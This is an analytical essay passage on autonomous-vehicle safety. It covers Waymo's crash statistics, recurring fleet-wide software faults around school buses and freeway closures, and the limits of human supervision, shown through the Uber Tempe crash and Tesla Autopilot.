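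The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had begun only limited service there in 2024, so a few crashes could have changed the result. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026 and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

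The San Francisco result is harder to interpret. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, which probably includes many streets quieter than the ones Waymo used. Waymo also notes that California's police records systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. Both problems would make human drivers look safer than they are, but that doesn't mean the true reduction is as large as in Phoenix.

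The study's method is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, and companies may describe their own crashes favourably. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read the descriptions of automated-vehicle crashes filed by all reporting companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. The model may have misread some of the descriptions, but the discrepancy is a reason to check descriptions against measurements.

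Jang's model also used rules similar to those of the IIHS researchers. It classified 26.8 percent of crashes as serious enough to report, compared with the researchers' 21.6 percent. If Waymo's count of 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the overall reduction would be about 60 percent instead of 68.

Jang also examined how empty cars, which have no occupants to injure, lower the injury figures. About 52 percent of the driverless vehicles that crashed had nobody inside. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent caused an injury, but 44 percent did when the car had passengers. If every car had been occupied and this ratio held for Waymo's whole record, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. The reduction would still be very large, at about 72 percent.

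Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a strong reply because it means empty cars can't be the main explanation for the reduction in injuries.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims contain some information about who was responsible for a crash, while police reports contain little, because the other party usually claims against the liability insurance of the driver who caused the damage. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. According to Human Progress, which reprinted part of Waymo's announcement, there were 9 property damage claims where 78 were expected, a reduction of 88 percent, and 2 injury claims where 26 were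 expected, a reduction of 92 percent.

Compared only with cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's cars still had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries, according to Waymo (2024). This comparison helps account for Waymo's cars being newer than most. Many recent cars brake automatically in an emergency or warn the driver of a collision, which makes them safer than older ones.

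Swiss Re's data make the human-driver baseline more independent than in most such comparisons, and Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the partnership as unpaid. But the two injury claims are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent, and both were still open when the study appeared. A claim isn't a finding of fault, and a company may pay one to avoid a dispute. Some injured people never file a claim. The study covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

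### Deaths

Waymo's total mileage is now close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to December 2024, but at least two have happened since. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for machines, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved a Waymo with nobody inside.

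The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was slowing to turn right into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit it from behind. The rider fell into the road. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Boing Boing (2025) said another vehicle struck him less than a second later and drove off. The rider died in hospital.

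Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million. With so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.7. The national average of 1.09 is well inside that range, so we can't tell from these numbers whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than human drivers. The average is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths.

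Serious injuries provide indirect evidence about deaths. High speed, failure to give way and many other factors cause both, so a 95 percent reduction in serious injuries and deaths combined makes a large increase in deaths unlikely. But the combined total is so small that a few missing cases would matter. Waymo's city figures imply one case in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. If both deaths are among these three, only one case remains to account for all the serious injuries that people survived.

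The count may also rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it has not obtained the report before publishing. In June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. If the Tempe death is the one case in Phoenix, then either this crash is not yet in the total or the police judged the injuries less severe. Even if the total doubled to six, it would still be about 90 percent below the benchmark.

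### Average drivers or careful ones

The human crash rate used as a benchmark for driverless cars includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock reported that alcohol was a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. A driverless car could therefore be safer than the average driver because it avoids these causes of crashes, even if it handled difficult situations worse than a careful person would.

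In some of its simulations, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. But if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes per mile as the average, the expected number would fall from 58 to 29, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 90 percent lower. To match Waymo's rate of injury crashes, careful drivers would have to be 5.6 times as safe as the average.

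The right comparison depends on the decision. A city that wants to know how Waymo affects its injury total should compare Waymo with the average driver, because all kinds of drivers are on its roads. A sober person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo needs the stricter comparison with sober drivers. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi needs a comparison with taxi drivers, but no public data cover their crashes and miles well enough to make it.

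### New software and old miles

RAND's calculation treats every mile as a test of the same car. In a mailing-list exchange reproduced in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Lorenzo Strigini explained that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo changes both by regularly updating its software and expanding into new areas, so some of its 271.3 million miles are evidence about software it no longer uses.

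Many of the miles are recent. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles in four of its cities by December 2025 and 262.7 million in the same cities by June 2026, so about 35 percent of the total came from the latest six months. The overall reduction in injury crashes was 82 percent at both dates. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in those six months, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 76 percent.

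A shorter problem could go unnoticed by an outsider who looked only at the total, though engineers might notice it. Waymo drives about 8 million miles in two weeks. If a faulty update doubled the rate of injury crashes for that long, it would cause about five extra injury crashes and lower the overall reduction by only about half a percentage point.

Waymo agrees that past results can't show whether a new version is ready. To judge readiness, it uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo can then use road data to check whether its earlier safety cases were right. The record so far is good evidence that Waymo's process works, but Waymo still has to use that process to find the faults in each new version.

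### Freeways and other companies

The comparisons with police data cover only surface streets, so they provide little evidence about safety on freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. A car whose software can't handle a situation can often brake and wait without much danger at city speeds, but on a freeway other drivers have less time to react, as the crash on US 101 showed. The benchmark would also be harder to beat, because people have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets. The comparisons also provide little evidence about driving in snow, since none of Waymo's five cities gets much of it.

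Other companies cannot rely on Waymo's results either, because their cars have different sensors, software and operating areas. IIHS found 50 crashes serious enough to report among Cruise vehicles and 10 among Zoox vehicles, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. Crash counts alone don't show how safe the cars are, since ten crashes in 50 million miles would be a far better record than ten in 500,000. American law requires companies to report certain crashes but not the miles they drive.

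Tesla provides even less information. It reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 from its robotaxi service in Austin and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. It removes almost all the important details from the public versions of its reports, including the description of what happened. Outsiders can't tell how far the cars drove, how serious the other crashes were, or who caused them.

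Apollo Go, a large Chinese robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts by the public about automated vehicles crashing or having problems.

Jang compared the types of crashes that American driverless-car companies have, which gives some information about their safety even when their mileage is unknown. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. Driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Without the company that had the most crashes, the figure was 14, but the sample was so small that the true number could be anywhere from 0 to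 45.

This suggests that other companies' software is also good at keeping its distance from the car in front. It doesn't show that their cars are safe overall, because a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix of crash types.

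## Rare situations and errors that recur across a fleet

Waymo's low crash rate is an average over hundreds of millions of miles, most of them in ordinary traffic, so it can stay low even if the cars handle one unusual situation badly nearly every time they meet it. Human drivers' bad habits differ from person to person, but driverless cars in a fleet run the same software, so they share its faults and will tend to repeat the same mistakes wherever similar conditions arise.

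Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo changed its software each time, but more incidents followed. Waymo reported no collisions from either fault, so neither visibly affected its crash statistics.

### What a crash rate can hide

A fleet's injury-crash rate is a sum over all the situations its cars meet. Each situation contributes

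*encounters per mile × failures per encounter × injuries per failure*

If encounters are rare, the failure rate can be high without adding much to the total.

Stopped school buses are a good example. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes that every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's distance in late 2025. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that it meets 500 stopped buses a week and that one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child. Otherwise the cars match Waymo's record to June 2026, which works out at 1.35 injury crashes every 2 million miles, compared with 7.55 for human drivers.

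| Share of stopped buses the cars drive past | Illegal passes per week | Injury crashes per week, all causes | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.35 | 82% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.36 | 82% |
| 20% | 100 | 1.45 | 81% |
| 100% | 500 | 1.85 | 76% |

Even if the cars ignored every school bus, they would have 76 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If they ignored 2 percent of school buses, they would injure one child every 100 weeks on average, and nobody could detect the fault from the crash total.

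Failures per encounter would reveal the problem, but outsiders rarely know the number of encounters. In November 2025, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, about 1.5 times a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). That would be a failure rate of 1 percent if they met 150 stopped buses a week, or 0.1 percent if they met 1,500. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how often each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus.

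### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

A news report about a Waymo in Atlanta on September 22, 2025, led NHTSA to open the federal investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street and halted. It then swerved right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left across the front and drove away along the other side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and passed the stop arm and the bar that swings out from the front of the bus. NHTSA thought earlier incidents of this kind were very likely, given how far Waymo's cars drove each week.

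The Atlanta report prompted the Austin school district to review video from its own buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem, but by November 20 the district had found 19 cases of Waymo vehicles passing its buses. In one, a student had just walked in front of the Waymo and was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News, and on December 1 the company received its 20th citation of the school year.

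Waymo explained the fault in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room. The existing features for priority vehicles caused this behaviour only when combined with the new prediction method, so engineers who tested each part separately could easily have missed it.

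Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in illegal passes. On October 30, a company committee decided to send a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and November 17, then filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on December 10.

A recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect. Owners of ordinary cars usually have to take them to a dealer for the repair. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so its recalls often document repairs it has already made. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered software that predated a November 2024 release, but Waymo did not submit the report until May 2025.

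Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, but he didn't give failure rates for either. The Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these cars may not have received the update yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17. That delay can't explain the December 1 incident, when a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute while students boarded. The district's police chief described a video of the incident in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025).

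The violations continued into the new year, and Austin had documented 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). In one of them, on January 12, a remote worker wrongly told a waiting car that the bus had no active signals.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

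Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened between November 2025 and March 2026. There is also some evidence for Waymo's claim. If its cars in Austin had continued to receive 1.5 citations a week, the chance of none in ten weeks of school would have been less than one in a million. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and someone else to check the recording. The first failure that Waymo traced to the fault, on September 22, didn't lead to a citation, and Austin's cases went unnoticed until the district reviewed its video. The cars have probably improved in Austin if the district is still checking its video, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence of improvement in cities where fewer buses have cameras.

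### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The first incidents described in NHTSA's filing on construction zones, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in April 2026, when one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identified and responded to closures.

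On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction from the next lane by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a similar trip that month in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said he could see construction signs, lights and police in the distance when the car sped up. He remembered telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here."

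In the recall filing, Waymo blamed two software faults, which could occur separately or together. In the first, the car recognises the closed lane but enters it anyway, because the software gives too much weight to avoiding another hazard. In the second, the car doesn't recognise that the lane is closed.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software helped the cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo installed the software between June 16 and June 29 and started returning cars to freeways on June 25, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

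The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 that were carrying out a traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked that too, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he slowed down because he assumed that an officer swerving ahead of him with lights on did not want to be overtaken.

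TecnoAndroid's account of Waymo's later filing lists eight events involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that on November 6 Waymo limited where its cars could drive to keep them away from closed lanes. After the three new cases, Waymo tightened those limits on November 10 and 11.

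On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of their "recurring incursions" into places where people were working. The DMV will lift the order only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

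In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company's own counts don't fit that description well. They total 24 events between April 11 and November 9, even though Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of that time. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate a failure rate, because the number of closed lanes its cars avoided isn't public. But even a low rate would not explain why so many failures happened together, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November.

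Shared software can produce such clusters. Suppose ten cars approach each closure, and each car has a 1 percent chance of driving in. If people drive the cars and make mistakes independently, exactly one car will enter at about 9 percent of closures, and two or more at only 0.4 percent. If the cars run identical software and have identical views of the road, all ten will enter at 1 percent of closures and none at the rest. Both cases average one car for every ten closures, but ten cars in a row are much more dangerous to a road crew than one.

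Real fleets fall between these extremes, because light, traffic and viewing angle vary from car to car. Human mistakes aren't fully independent either. When the Waymo in Austin drove past the bus on January 12, the driver behind followed it.

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one of them for closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The company was still working on a permanent remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so its temporary remedy was to stay off freeways.

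### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

The second November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On May 8, 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at an intersection, and it did. While it waited, passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that had been hidden from view. The software had recognized the signal but stopped following it once the sensors could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished installing the correction on November 6.

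On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, also detected the hazard, floodwater that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. The road had a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo acknowledged in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that its cars might respond this way on faster roads. On the day of the incident, it began restricting driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions don't seem to have been enough. CBS News reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May as its cars were entering flooded streets.

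### Why fixes fail

Engineers can correct only the causes they have identified, and the same behaviour can have several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the school-bus fault it fixed in November 2025, but Austin alone had issued 20 by December 1, so at least eight had another cause or no cause that Waymo had confirmed. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates the earliest of Atlanta's six cases to May 2025, months before the software release that Waymo blamed. The November update also contained other improvements for school buses, but its main correction could not have prevented the earliest incidents.

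The freeway cases followed a similar pattern. Waymo's first response dealt with planned closures, which its cars had mishandled in Phoenix. A car with data on ramp closures can still drive between cones from the next lane, as happened a month later. Each new rule may work in the situation it was written for and fail in the next one. Hogan, who had no rule for traffic breaks, worked out what the police were trying to do, and could probably have done the same if they had used motorcycles or a parked truck.

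Even a large number of tests can miss such variations. According to the recall filing, Waymo deployed the school-bus correction only after "successful validation". But the bus may be ahead, oncoming or across a junction, and it may be starting to load, loading or finishing. With three types of road and three levels of light, that makes 81 combinations, and rain, parked cars or children would add more.

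A car can pass a test based on RAND's formula and still fail often in a rare situation. If engineers want 95 percent confidence that a car fails at fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, they need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. The imaginary fleet that meets 500 buses a week could complete this test in six weeks. But if only 1 encounter in 200 involves a bus seen from a side street, the test will include about 15 of them. A car that fails at a tenth of those still has a 21 percent chance of getting through all 15 without a mistake. It would also meet the overall target, since these failures add only 1 in 2,000 to the total rate. The engineers would have to think of side streets in advance and test them separately.

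Conflicts between hazards are harder to fix because the right action depends on comparing two dangers. Suppose a car's planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. A stalled car is ahead, and staying in the lane carries a penalty of 5 points. The next lane might be closed, so the penalty for moving into it is a fixed number of points multiplied by the software's confidence that the lane is closed. These numbers are invented because Waymo's filing doesn't include its real ones.

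| Penalty for entering a closed lane | 90% confident it is closed | 50% confident | 30% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 7.2, stays | 4.0, enters | 2.4, enters |
| 12 points | 10.8, stays | 6.0, stays | 3.6, enters |
| 20 points | 18.0, stays | 10.0, stays | 6.0, stays |

Suppose several cars enter a closed lane when their software is 50 percent confident that it is closed, and engineers raise the penalty for entering a closed lane from 8 to 12. When they replay those incidents, every car stays out, so the correction seems to work. But on another night, dim lights or widely spaced cones may reduce the software's confidence to 30 percent, and the cars will enter again. Raising the penalty to 20 prevents this too, but a few stray cones beside an open lane may also make the software 30 percent confident that the lane is closed, and the car will then stay behind a stalled vehicle when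 it should move over.

Better recognition helps more than a higher penalty because it raises the car's confidence that a lane is closed when it is, and lowers that confidence when the lane is open. Waymo's June update sensibly aimed to improve both recognition and priorities, but it wasn't enough. Waymo has not published a detailed explanation of what went wrong in the autumn, so the new incidents could have involved unfamiliar layouts, badly chosen priorities or some other fault.

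The school-bus fault also involved a conflict, between waiting for the bus and getting out of its way. Flooding may involve one too, because a car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind. Engineers can't settle these conflicts by programming the car to stop whenever it is unsure, because stopping can itself cause harm, as it can during a blackout.

### Correcting every car at once

The main counterargument is that a fleet can learn from one car's mistake. A ticket for passing a school bus may change one driver's behaviour, but it has no effect on anyone else's. Six vehicles passed a school bus in Austin on January 12, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Only one was a Waymo, and it was the first to stop. Waymo can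 send new software to that car and thousands of others, but the other five drivers would have to be corrected individually.

Waymo also found some of its own mistakes, including the first school-bus failure, which it identified through its monitoring. Every car had the correction eight weeks later. Changing the habits of 3,000 human drivers would probably take longer. According to the recall filing, the cars' systems for avoiding people and collisions kept working while the cars drove past the buses. This reduces the danger, but a child in front of a bus may still be hidden from the sensors until the last moment.

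But an update can spread a fault as efficiently as a correction. The August 2025 release put the school-bus fault into thousands of cars within weeks, much faster than bad habits spread among human drivers.

Waymo can restrict its cars within a day to keep them out of a dangerous situation, as it did after the flood in San Antonio and the Bay Area incidents in May. This is an advantage over human drivers, but it depends on drawing the limits correctly, and the limits of November 6 failed within three days. Teaching the cars to handle such situations reliably has taken much longer. For school buses, about four months passed between the completed update and the start of the period without citations. Waymo returned its cars to freeways after the June update but had to withdraw them again in November.

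Outside experts generally welcomed California's order. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman calls it firmer than regulators' earlier responses, and a good thing because the incidents were concerning. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in the same article that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often can't understand context. The two views are compatible. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, but that rate doesn't show how often the cars drive through lines of cones and endanger the road workers behind them.

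## Human supervision as a safeguard

Engineers can't foresee every mistake their software will make, so companies often rely on a person to catch the rest. Uber put operators in its test cars, Tesla tells drivers to watch the road, Waymo employs remote staff who assist its cars on request, and IBM sold Watson to doctors who were free to reject its advice.

Human supervision works as a safeguard only if the person notices the error, has time to respond, knows what to do and has the authority to do it. If each condition independently held 90 percent of the time, the person would stop only about 66 percent of errors (0.9⁴).

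### Automation complacency

Long before anyone sold a self-driving car, psychologists doubted that people could supervise automatic systems effectively. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined industrial control rooms, where operators watched automatic equipment and took over when something went wrong. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

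Operators who notice a fault may not be ready to deal with it. Manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a machine may control it no better than a beginner. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. She also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asking a person to check those decisions.

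Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention when supervising a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal report on a fatal crash involving an Uber test car, reviews research on the problem. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so better software can make its supervisor less useful. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

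| The software fails once every | Failures per million miles | Share the supervisor misses | Missed failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 miles | 100 | 50% | 50 |

Here the software becomes 100 times as reliable, but the number of missed failures only halves. A company that assumed its supervisors would still miss 1 percent of failures would expect one missed failure per million miles in the last row instead of 50.

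### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the SUV had been travelling at about 45 mph.

The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away. To predict where an object would go, the software combined its recent positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

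| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
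| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software kept restarting its record of the woman's positions, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane. A continuous record would have shown her crossing steadily towards the SUV's lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have helped, because Uber had not programmed the software to treat crossing mid-block as a pedestrian's likely goal, although it could sometimes infer a crossing from a pedestrian's movement. Uber should have expected this situation, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained operators to watch for jaywalkers.

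With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but no sound alerted the operator when it started. An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began a plan to slow down gradually. Uber allowed the software to brake at the maximum permitted level only if that would prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

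Based on the recorded speeds, a rough estimate is that immediate braking at the software's maximum would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the SUV would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. Removing the delay alone might therefore not have saved her.

The standard Volvo had collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, also found in a track test that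 a standard car either avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance down began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, during which the car travelled more than 300 feet. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision.

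The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start braking. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The operator had the authority and training to act, and probably enough time, but she didn't notice the danger.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

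The show was already playing when this operator reached the public road, so half an hour of boredom can't explain her behaviour. Experience is a more likely explanation, since she had completed the same loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for good overall performance a few months earlier. Prosecutors later charged her, but many of her colleagues faced the same temptation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones, although it rarely checked the videos from the cameras facing them.

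About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one so it could run more cars. The second person's job had been to record unusual events, but they could have noticed a hazard or seen that the operator was watching television. By March 2018 the software depended on the operator to act in an emergency while the operator was relying on the software, and Uber had removed the second person and disabled Volvo's automatic braking.

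### Ordinary drivers and Tesla Autopilot

Uber's operators were trained employees whom the company could dismiss, while Tesla gave a similar job to its customers. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, controls the car's speed and keeps it in its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes its review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. NHTSA set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on or was not relevant.

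In 211 crashes, the largest remaining group, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, a person or an obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
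| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 65 mph a car travels about 480 feet in that time, which is enough for an attentive driver to stop or steer away. Yet among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures rule out the explanation that most of these hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. But they don't show how often supervision fails, because drivers who took over in time had no crash to report. NHTSA couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot either, because Tesla mostly receives data from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to American police.

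The drivers had also passed Autopilot's own checks on whether they were engaged. A driver could pass these checks without watching the road, just as an operator can write down readings without noticing them. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak check with software that put few limits on how drivers used it. It also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while other companies used words such as "assist".

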